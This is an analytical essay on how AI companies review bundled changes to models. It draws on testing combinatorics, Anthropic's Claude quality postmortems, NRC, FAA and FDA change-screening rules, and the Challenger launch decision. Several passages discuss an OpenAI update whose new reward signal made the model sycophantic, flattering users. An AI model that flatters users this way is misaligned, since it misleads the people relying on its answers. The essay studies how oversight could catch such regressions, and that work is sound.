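### Twenty-eight pairs and 256 combinations

A bundle of *k* changes contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Each change can be included or left out, so there are 2^*k* combinations, counting the old version with none of them. Eight changes make 28 pairs and 256 combinations. Sixteen make 120 pairs and 65,536 combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

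Testers have to choose which versions to build. For eight changes, the options look like this:

| Versions tested | Number to build | What testers can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change alone | 8 | A change that does harm by itself | Harm that needs two or more changes |
| The full bundle | 1 | Harm in the version users will get | Which change caused it, and faults that another change hides |
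| The full bundle, then with each change removed in turn | 9 | Changes without which the harm disappears | The cause, if either of two changes is enough to produce the harm |
| Every pair | 28 | Harm from any two changes | Harm that needs three or more |
| Every combination | 256, including the old version | Harm from any combination | Whatever the tests don't measure |

Changes that pass review separately can fail together simply because their effects add up. Suppose reviewers would reject a model if its score on a sycophancy test rose by 5 points or more, and each of three changes adds 2 points. Each change would pass alone, and any pair would pass with a rise of 4, but all three together would fail with a rise of 6. Removing any one of them would bring the rise back to 4, so reviewers would learn that all three contribute to the failure.

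If a fourth change also adds 2 points, the bundle's score rises by 8, and removing any single change still leaves a rise of 6. A reviewer who looks only at whether each version passes would conclude that no change made a difference. The score would drop by 2 points each time, so testers should look at the scores as well as the pass mark. OpenAI's description of several changes that together tipped the balance sounds more like this simple addition than an unusual interaction between two features.

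Small effects take more test prompts to detect, though. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting a 2-point rise as reliably as a 6-point rise takes about nine times as many prompts. Testing more versions also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless versions, testing 256 of them would produce about 13 false alarms.

With a fractional factorial design, testers can estimate the average effect of each of the eight changes from only 16 versions: the old one, the full bundle and fourteen chosen sets of four changes. Pairwise interactions don't distort these estimates, but interactions among three or more changes can. To estimate all 28 pairwise interactions separately, testers need a larger design of 64 versions.

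How long it takes to isolate a change's effect also depends on the layer where the change was made. A company can delete a line from a system prompt in seconds and rerun the tests, but to remove a reward signal it has to train the model again. If a training run took two days and the company could do only one at a time, removing each of eight changes in turn would take 16 days, and training a model with every combination would take well over a year.

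OpenAI didn't need any of this to detect the problem with HH. It tested the full bundle, which was the right version to test, but didn't measure sycophancy. One good sycophancy test on that one model would probably have caught the problem. The combinations matter more for the next step, deciding what to take out.

### Mixed changes in front of a human reviewer

Bundling could also make changes harder to read. Software researchers call a change that mixes separate tasks "tangled". In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller manually examined more than 7,000 sets of changes in five open-source Java projects and found that 7 to 20% of bug fixes also contained other work. The abstract gives up to 15%, but an extended version of the study, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, confirms the wider range. Both figures are lower bounds, because the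 researchers classified a change only when they had no doubt and left most undecided. Of the tangled changes, 73% combined just two tasks.

A later line-by-line study, *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, estimates that only 17 to 32% of the changes in bug-fixing commits alter the code to fix the bug. The rest may include related work, such as tests or documentation for the same fix.

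Herzig and Zeller measured how tangled changes, which combine unrelated edits, harm researchers rather than reviewers. On average, tangling caused at least 16.6% of source files to be wrongly linked to bug reports, which would mislead anyone who used the history to find the most fault-prone code. They thought tangling was natural and caused developers no trouble. An AI company that uses its change history to decide what needs close review could be misled in the same way.

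di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the effect on reviewers directly. They asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. The lines contained two tasks, a new behaviour for an enemy and a reorganisation of existing code, with three planted defects. Half the participants got everything in one pull request, and the other half got one pull request for each task.

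| Result | One mixed request | Two separate requests | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | No |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | Yes (*p* = 0.03) |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | No |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | No |

Splitting the change into separate requests didn't help people find more defects, work faster or understand its purpose better. Participants with separate requests did raise fewer false alarms, and screen recordings showed that they looked at more of the surrounding code. But the false-alarm result is based on seven comments in total, and the researchers ran several comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

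With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in defects found. The change was also small, and participants had no deadline or queue of other reviews. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did review tasks better, and in about the same time, when changes were separated. The evidence that splitting changes helps reviewers read them is therefore weaker than the common advice to split them suggests, though di Biase and colleagues found no sign that reviewing split changes takes longer.

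### Three faults at once

When several changes go wrong together, engineers have trouble working out what users are complaining about. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the software that runs Claude overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Introduced | Fault | Models affected | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
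| August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| August 25–26 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routine change.

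The third fault traced back to a workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes made the most probable word disappear. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a different bug in the software that picks likely words quickly. The new code passed review partly because nobody knew what the old code was doing. A release can interact with changes from months earlier, so reviewers who count only the changes in the current bundle will underestimate the number of combinations.

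Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the combined reports looked like random variation. Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared.

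Much the same thing happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about quality to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short.

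InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints for Fortune on April 14 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, and Anthropic published its explanation nine days later.

Two unrelated experiments made the March 26 bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. The change that introduced the bug had already passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

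The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing and shipped alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the instruction. The company says the harm came from combining the instruction with other prompt changes. It now promises to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to see what each does.

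These faults affected quality, and Anthropic doesn't report that they made Claude more dangerous. A safety fault could be harder to diagnose because it might appear too rarely to prompt many complaints.

### The case for small releases

A company can avoid some of these problems by releasing one change at a time. If complaints rise after a release that contains a single change, engineers know where to look first, and they can undo it without losing seven others. Releasing eight changes in sequence covers only eight of the 255 possible combinations of new changes, but those are the eight that users get. Reviewers would still need to compare each release with older ones as well as the previous one, since small shifts can add up unnoticed.

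The best-known evidence on small releases and approval comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA again stressed small batches in its findings on AI-assisted development. DORA also found that formal approval by people outside the team proposing a change, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, hurt delivery performance. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in use. DORA (2019) recommends review by colleagues during development, with automated checks to catch problems early.

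Slow approvals can also encourage bundling. If every request to a board takes two weeks, a team has good reason to put ten changes into one request. The anonymous reference site sysdesign-wiki makes this argument and quotes the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. The explanation is plausible, but those firms may also have simpler or better-built systems that make it easier to release often.

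DORA's evidence has the same difficulty. It relies heavily on people's answers about their own organisations. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. A survey like this can show that external approval and slow delivery go together, but companies may impose approval boards on systems that are already fragile or after a bad failure. If so, a board could prevent some failures without being associated with a lower failure rate.

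Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's measures of performance include how quickly and how often a team releases. An approval board slows releases almost by definition, so part of the result follows from the choice of measures.

The survey is more useful as a warning about routine changes than as a case against safety committees at AI companies. A change fail rate has the same weakness as a revert rate, so a board meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon could do its job well for years without affecting either rate. The DORA findings do give AI companies a reason to keep minor edits away from such a board, since those edits would otherwise queue up and arrive as a bundle.

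### Training runs that can't be divided

OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, but this didn't help because the problem came from the combined model. To release the changes separately too, OpenAI would have had to train and launch a series of models, each with one more change than the last. That takes more computing power and staff time, and every model needs its own evaluation.

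Even then, the changes wouldn't be as separate as edits to code. A new reward signal changes how much influence the existing ones have, which can shift the model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the signal's purpose. Engineers can't delete the part of the finished weights that came from thumbs-up ratings. Two training runs with the same recipe can also produce slightly different models, so engineers may need to repeat runs to find out whether a small difference came from chance.

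Some changes also should ship together. A new tool may need a new classifier to block its misuse, and releasing the tool first would leave users unprotected. Anthropic tuned Claude Code's prompt for Opus 4.7 because that model wrote longer answers than its predecessor, so shipping the model with the old prompt would have given users longer answers.

Small releases can still overlap. The three Claude Code changes went out on separate dates over six weeks, but users experienced them as one long decline because the second arrived before Anthropic had reversed the first. Small releases make diagnosis easier only if a company leaves enough time between them to see the effects, or uses a staged rollout to give different changes to different groups of users.

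A company that has to ship a large training update can at least avoid changing system prompts, routing rules and default settings on the same day, unless the new model needs those changes. Delaying an optional prompt edit by a week does little harm, and if the new model then behaves strangely, engineers have one less possible cause to rule out.

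## How do nuclear, aviation and medical-device rules decide which changes need full review?

An AI company that doesn't want to send minor edits to its safety committee has to decide which edits are minor before anyone has examined them closely. Nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers and medical-device makers have the same problem. US regulators in all three fields rely on change screening, a quick first test of whether a change needs a full safety review. The business that wants the change usually does the screening. It sends the few changes that could affect safety to a deeper review, often by the regulator, and records why the others didn't need one.

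The evidence here is mostly the regulations and official guidance, which show what businesses must do but not how well they do it.

### Eight questions at a nuclear plant

A US nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner keeps a safety analysis report that describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents considered, and the calculations showing that the plant can cope with them. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the owner change the plant without asking the NRC first if the change meets certain criteria. A summary that the NRC reproduced from a public comment divides the process into three steps.

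1. The owner checks whether a more specific regulation already covers the change. If one does, the owner follows that regulation instead.
2. The owner screens the change by checking whether it would adversely affect a design function, meaning a job that the safety report relies on a piece of equipment to do. The way operators control that equipment counts too, as do the calculations showing that it works. A change with no such effect can go ahead.
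3. The owner evaluates any remaining change against eight questions. A single "yes" means the owner needs a licence amendment from the NRC before making the change.

The eight questions are whether the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the safety report
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident in the report
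- more than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction in the report
- make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
- depart from the report's methods of calculation

The owner also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence.

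Suppose a plant has two backup cooling pumps that each start in 10 seconds. The safety report assumes that cooling water may take 30 seconds to arrive and that one pump may fail, but not both. The owner wants to fit new motors that take 12 seconds to start. The slower start adversely affects a design function, so the change needs an evaluation.

The change passes. The pumps run only after something has gone wrong, so slower motors don't make accidents more frequent, and the new motors are as reliable as the old ones. Twelve seconds is well within the 30 assumed in the report, so the calculated consequences and fuel temperatures stay the same. A broken motor still disables one pump, and the owner hasn't changed any calculation methods. The owner records these reasons and fits the motors.

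Suppose the owner also wants to replace each pump's separate electrical controls with a small computer, and both computers run the same program. One programming error could then stop both pumps at once, a failure the report doesn't cover. The answer to the sixth question is therefore "yes", and the owner needs an amendment even if each computer worked perfectly when engineers tested it alone.

### What counts as minimal

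The questions depend heavily on the words "more than minimal". In 1997 the NRC reported that its staff and plant owners interpreted the language of an earlier version of the rule differently, which caused trouble in daily use. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, then accepted a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, as a way to comply. Guidance hasn't removed the difficulty. According to comments on a later draft appendix, published by the NRC, the appendix's examples weren't complete enough to help a plant owner decide whether a change passed the screen.

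Small losses can also add up, because an owner compares each change with the current safety report, which includes changes the owner has already approved under the same rule. Suppose an owner treats a change as minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining margin between a calculated radiation dose and the legal limit. Ten changes that each used a tenth of the remaining margin would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original margin, and none would have needed an amendment on that ground.

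The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let reactor owners make more use of quantitative risk estimates to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* gives the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core as one such measure. Owners could also switch to some new methods of calculation without asking the NRC first, if they had an NRC-approved programme for checking their computer models. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

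Numbers would give owners and inspectors a firmer basis for argument than an adjective. But the owner would produce the estimates, which are least trustworthy for failures nobody has seen yet. The second change has the NRC focus on the process that produces the calculations instead of each calculation, so a mistake in approving that process could affect many later changes.

### Minor, major and significant changes to aircraft

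The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. *Changes to Type Certificates* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other design change is major, apart from separate categories for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved under a method the FAA accepts before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify in writing that it has done so.

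The FAA also has to decide which edition of the safety rules a change must meet. Manufacturers modify successful designs for decades, while the rules get stricter. In 2000 the agency issued *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and making more changes to old ones. The FAA later explained that successive small changes had made products significantly different from the originals.

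Under the resulting changed-product rule, section 21.101, a change must by default meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. The FAA must consider the change together with all previous relevant design changes, which makes it harder to split a large redesign into pieces that each look insignificant. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

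| Kind of change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Minor | Get approval under a method the FAA accepts |
| Major but not significant | Show that the change and affected areas comply, possibly with older rules |
| Major and significant | Meet the latest rules, unless they would add little safety or be impractical in a given area |
| So extensive that the FAA must re-examine almost the whole design | Apply for a new type certificate |

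The last row comes from *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Each step down the table costs the manufacturer more, so manufacturers have a reason to argue that a change belongs in a category for smaller changes. Boeing got even the 737 MAX certified as a change to a design from the 1960s.

In 2012 the FAA revised the rule to require compliance only for the change and the areas it affects, instead of the whole changed product. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on someone finding every affected area.

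Aviation also has a deadline, but unlike the ones that rush drug regulators, it can lead to stricter requirements if missed. An application to change a large passenger aircraft is valid for five years. If the FAA hasn't approved the change by then, the manufacturer must file again or ask for an extension. Either way, the application gets a later date, so the change may have to meet newer rules.

### Tracing a software change

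Makers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires links between what the software must do, the code that does it and the tests that check it. When engineers change the code, they do a change impact analysis, which lists the safety claims and tests the change could invalidate.

Suppose a program must warn pilots within five seconds when fuel falls below a set level, and an engineer changes how it averages readings from the fuel sensor. Traceability links connect the changed code to the five-second requirement and to the tests for the warning. The engineer also looks for other code that uses the average, such as an estimate of how far the aircraft can fly, and checks that the new calculation doesn't delay other tasks on the same processor. The team then knows which tests to repeat. If the warning now takes seven seconds, the change has broken a safety requirement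 and can hardly count as minor.

The analysis can miss a change's effects if the links are incomplete. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding a second bug. A trace that recorded only the workaround's intended purpose would have missed that bug.

### Who approves for the FAA

The FAA can delegate some of its approvals to people outside the agency. Some are individual engineers, and others work in a unit of the manufacturer under an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets them find on the FAA's behalf that a design complies. Those in the unit often know the aircraft better than FAA staff do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Usually, no public agency appoints or supervises an AI company's safety reviewers.

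### Software in medical devices

Most makers of moderately risky medical devices in the United States get permission to sell them by submitting a 510(k), a notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law requires a new 510(k) if a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is nonbinding FDA guidance, explains how to decide whether a software change requires one.

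A manufacturer first considers whether it intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it probably needs a new submission, even if the effect would be an improvement. If not, it works through four questions.

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the manufacturer can usually record it and go ahead.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? A repair of this kind usually doesn't need a submission either.
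3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Does it need a new or modified safety control to prevent such harm? A "yes" to either part usually means a new submission.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.

The FDA's paired examples show how fine the distinctions are.

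| Device | Change that needs a submission | Similar change that passes the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Let the instrument tip move further after a fault | Calculate movement more accurately and keep the old limit |
| Laboratory analyser | Raise throughput by 20% by shortening a chemical reaction | Raise it by 5% by moving samples faster |
| Brain-activity monitor | Add a new measurement for diagnosis | Remove a measurement that customers don't use |

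In another example, a pump that delivers fluids to patients has one alarm for a blocked tube. The manufacturer replaces it with two, so that staff know which side of the pump has the blockage. The change should make patients safer, but it needs a submission because it alters a control that prevents serious harm. An AI company that replaces a safety classifier with a better one is in a similar position, since the new classifier may miss things that the old one blocked.

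Some of the advice applies beyond medical devices. The number of lines or files changed is a poor guide to risk, since a new company logo may affect many software modules and still be harmless. Heavy edits to a device's test scripts can be a sign that something important in the software has changed. Changing code with clear boundaries between its parts is also less likely to have unexpected effects than changing loosely organised code.

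The FDA says a manufacturer that has decided not to submit a change for review should reconsider if routine tests produce unexpected results. But good test results don't remove the need for a submission if the manufacturer's analysis shows that the change could significantly affect safety.

The FDA also differs from the NRC's proposal on probability. It advises that traditional statistics can't determine how likely software is to fail, because software failures tend to come from systematic faults instead of random wear. It therefore advises manufacturers to judge risk by severity alone when they can't estimate the overall probability of harm. This makes the screen more cautious for dangerous functions, but it also sends some changes to full review when the failures they could cause are very unlikely.

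### Adding up small changes

The FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the last version it cleared, or with the original if it has cleared no changes since. Suppose a heart monitor's maker sets its threshold for a significant change at a drop of one percentage point in the share of dangerous rhythms detected, then makes five updates that each lower detection by 0.8 points. If it compared each update with the one before, all five would fall below the threshold, and the monitor would end up 4 points worse. Compared with the cleared version, the second update is 1.6 points worse and needs a submission.

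Manufacturers should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. If only one change needs a submission, the others can go ahead immediately as long as they work independently of it. The manufacturer must still describe some of those other changes in its next submission, so that the FDA has a complete picture of the device. A harmless repair therefore doesn't have to wait for a risky feature, which weakens one reason for bundling them.

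Manufacturers care a lot about where the FDA sets the threshold for full review. According to the National Law Review, a 2011 draft on device changes caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again.

### Changes approved in advance

These questions work poorly for AI devices. A company retrains a diagnostic model to make it more accurate, so most retraining could significantly affect how well the device works and would require a new submission.

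In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA authority to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications the manufacturer expects to make
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve
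- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and gets the required results.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The software detects 90% of strokes on images from two makes of scanner, and the company wants to retrain it for a third. Under the protocol, the company may release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of strokes on the new scanner, loses no more than one percentage point on the old ones, and doesn't raise many more false alarms. A version that detected 91% on the new scanner but only 87% on the old ones would fail. If the company later wanted the software to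 look for tumours, it would need to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

The company commits to a pass mark before it sees the result, and an outside body has to agree that the mark is reasonable. OpenAI had no such arrangement, at least publicly, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

A plan can still be too weak. If the company tests the software on only 400 scans that show strokes, a measured detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the test can't reliably enforce a limit of one point. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model will pass. If a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that independently tests ten such models has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A good plan would need enough scans and either a limit on retries or fresh test data for each attempt.

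### When the screener gets it wrong

| | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | The plant's owner | The manufacturer, under a method the FAA accepts, while the FAA decides what is significant | The manufacturer |
| What it compares the change with | The current safety report, including earlier changes the owner approved | The certified design and all relevant earlier changes | Usually the last version the FDA cleared |
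| What evidence it keeps | A written evaluation, with a summary to the NRC at least every 24 months | Data and a signed statement of compliance for major changes | An analysis on file, which FDA investigators can ask to see |
| What happens after a mistake | Inspectors may find that the owner needed an amendment | The FAA can order design changes to correct an unsafe condition | The manufacturer can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it |

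In nuclear power and medical devices, the regulator usually learns that a company wrongly skipped full review only after the change is in use. The owner of a nuclear plant must keep records of physical changes until the plant's licence ends, so inspectors have a long time to find a bad decision. But the owner's 24-month report only has to cover changes that affect a design function, calculation or method of control. If the owner wrongly decides that a change affects none of these, it may never appear in the report.

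The NRC relies on periodic inspections, which it says provide assurance that owners have sought the amendments they needed. The NRC is assessing its own system, and the best-known dispute over the rule is a reason to treat that assessment with some caution.

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant largely under section 50.59. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after about a year of use, and Edison closed the plant for good in 2013. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the new design had needed a licence amendment. The NRC's inspector general found in 2014 that the agency had missed a chance to spot weaknesses in Edison's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. But an amendment might not have prevented the leak, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the conditions that made the tubes vibrate,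 and NRC reviewers could have accepted the same calculation.

Inspectors struggle to find the dangerous changes that a screen misses because they are rare. Suppose a business makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are dangerous. Its screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so reviewers get 116 changes instead of 1,000. But 2 dangerous changes are among the 884 that nobody reviews in depth, and an inspector who picks 50 of those at random has only about an 11% chance of seeing either one. Finding no dangerous changes in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the screen works, and inspectors will do better if they choose changes to the most hazardous equipment.

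Inspectors also need the experience to recognise a bad argument. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency has been losing staff faster than normal and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. In May 2026 commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. If the NRC also lets plant owners decide more for themselves, it will depend more on inspections while having fewer people who can do them well.

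### What a trained model lacks

All three systems were built for products with a written design. Engineers can say what a pump or a fuel warning must do, which parts do it and which tests check it. Nobody writes a specification for most of what a large AI model does, so its developer has to test the model to learn how it behaves.

That undermines several of the methods above.

- Engineers can trace a line of aircraft code to a requirement, but they can't do this for the numbers in a model's weights. After retraining, "affected areas" may mean the whole model.
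- The NRC's fifth and sixth questions depend on a list of accidents and malfunctions that someone has already analysed. AI companies test for some known dangers, but their lists are much less complete.
- A medical device can return to its cleared specification. An AI company can restore an old snapshot exactly, but a retrained model that passes the old tests may still behave differently elsewhere.

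PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the NRC issued separate guidance in June 2026 for plants whose safety case relies more on estimated probabilities, because the eight questions in section 50.59 may not readily apply to them. An AI company that copied those questions without a comparable safety analysis would have even less to check its answers against.

Screening works better for the parts around a model. A company can write down what a safety classifier must block, which tools a model may use and which users get access, then check each edit against that description. System prompts are harder to screen because nobody can reliably predict an edit's effects by reading it. Anthropic's system prompt edit asking for shorter answers in Claude Code looked minor but lowered test scores.

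A company could decide which changes to a model's weights need full review by looking at what it changed in training. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a new reward signal, which is close to what the FDA calls a "core algorithm" change. A rule that sent every such change to full review would have flagged the update even if no one suspected it would make the model flatter users, although reviewers would still have needed a test for flattery. The rule would probably send nearly every retraining to full review, so it would save reviewers little time.

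The change control plan is easier to adapt because it relies on measured results, so nobody has to trace a behaviour to a part of the model. But the stroke software does one job, and its maker can measure how often it is right, whereas people use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes, including some its developer never considered. A company could still agree limits in advance for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons or encouragement of delusions, and compare every update with the last fully reviewed version. But an update within those limits could cause a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

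## How did sign-off fail at NASA, Boeing and CrowdStrike?

NASA, Boeing and the security company CrowdStrike all ran formal checks before a launch or change, and each approved something that failed badly. Investigators questioned the people involved at NASA and Boeing and read their documents, so the public knows far more about those decisions than about any AI release. CrowdStrike investigated its own failure. These cases are famous because they failed, so they can show how an approval goes wrong but not how often.

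### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open within a fraction of a second, and a ring had to spring outwards to stay in contact with the metal, which rubber does slowly when cold. In 1985 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, tested how well a ring stayed in contact with moving metal. At 100°F (38°C) it kept contact, and at 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it still hadn't regained contact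 when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed, using testimony from people on both sides of the argument.

1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol staff told managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that the launch should wait until at least noon. One manager heard this as a recommendation to delay. His boss heard only questions that needed looking into.
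2. At 8:45 p.m. a larger group joined a second call. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any earlier flight.
3. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.
4. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Senior vice president Jerald Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.
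5. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later testified about why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The Commission itself made this criticism only about a different problem, the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had said it couldn't assure NASA that the ice was safe, and NASA seemed to want proof that it was dangerous.

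The reversal mattered because the evidence was incomplete. The engineers now had to find a reason not to launch, so inconclusive data favoured launching. The recommendation could therefore change from delay to launch without anyone on the call reinterpreting a test.

The way Rockwell's staff phrased their objection also kept NASA from understanding it. Rockwell's managers in California thought they had said the launch was unsafe. NASA heard that Rockwell couldn't give a 100% assurance, and the Commission agreed that this was ambiguous. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, pointed out that participants in a launch conference are supposed to answer "go" or "no-go", not "maybe".

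### How good was the engineers' evidence?

NASA's managers had reasons to doubt Thiokol's case. Soot had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about the cold when the managers asked him to. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected to inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He said a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

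But the people on the call compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found a strong relationship between temperature and damage. It also listed another possible cause. From the tenth flight onwards, NASA used a higher air pressure to leak-test the type of joint that failed on Challenger, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. The following counts sort the Commission's flight records for that type of joint by temperature and test pressure.

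| Conditions | Flights with known results | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test pressure, 66°F or warmer | 8 | 1 |
| Higher test pressure, 66°F or warmer | 11 | 2 |
| Higher test pressure, 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |

The pattern holds among the 15 flights after the pressure increase. Six had damage, including all four cold flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among those six is 15 in 1,365, or about 1%. The most recent cold flight had launched only two weeks earlier, and engineers may not have finished inspecting it. Leaving it out raises the figure to about 3%. The sample is tiny and the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results, so this isn't proof. But it is much better evidence than NASA's managers thought they had, and someone could have calculated it by hand that evening.

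The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had faced the same conditions, 24 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, by the same 95% bound used for model tests with no failures. None of those flights had launched with O-rings below 53°F.

Mulloy thought his own level of management had resolved the matter, so he didn't mention it when he spoke to the shuttle programme's manager later that night. The launch director and two more senior officials didn't know about Thiokol's objections either, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

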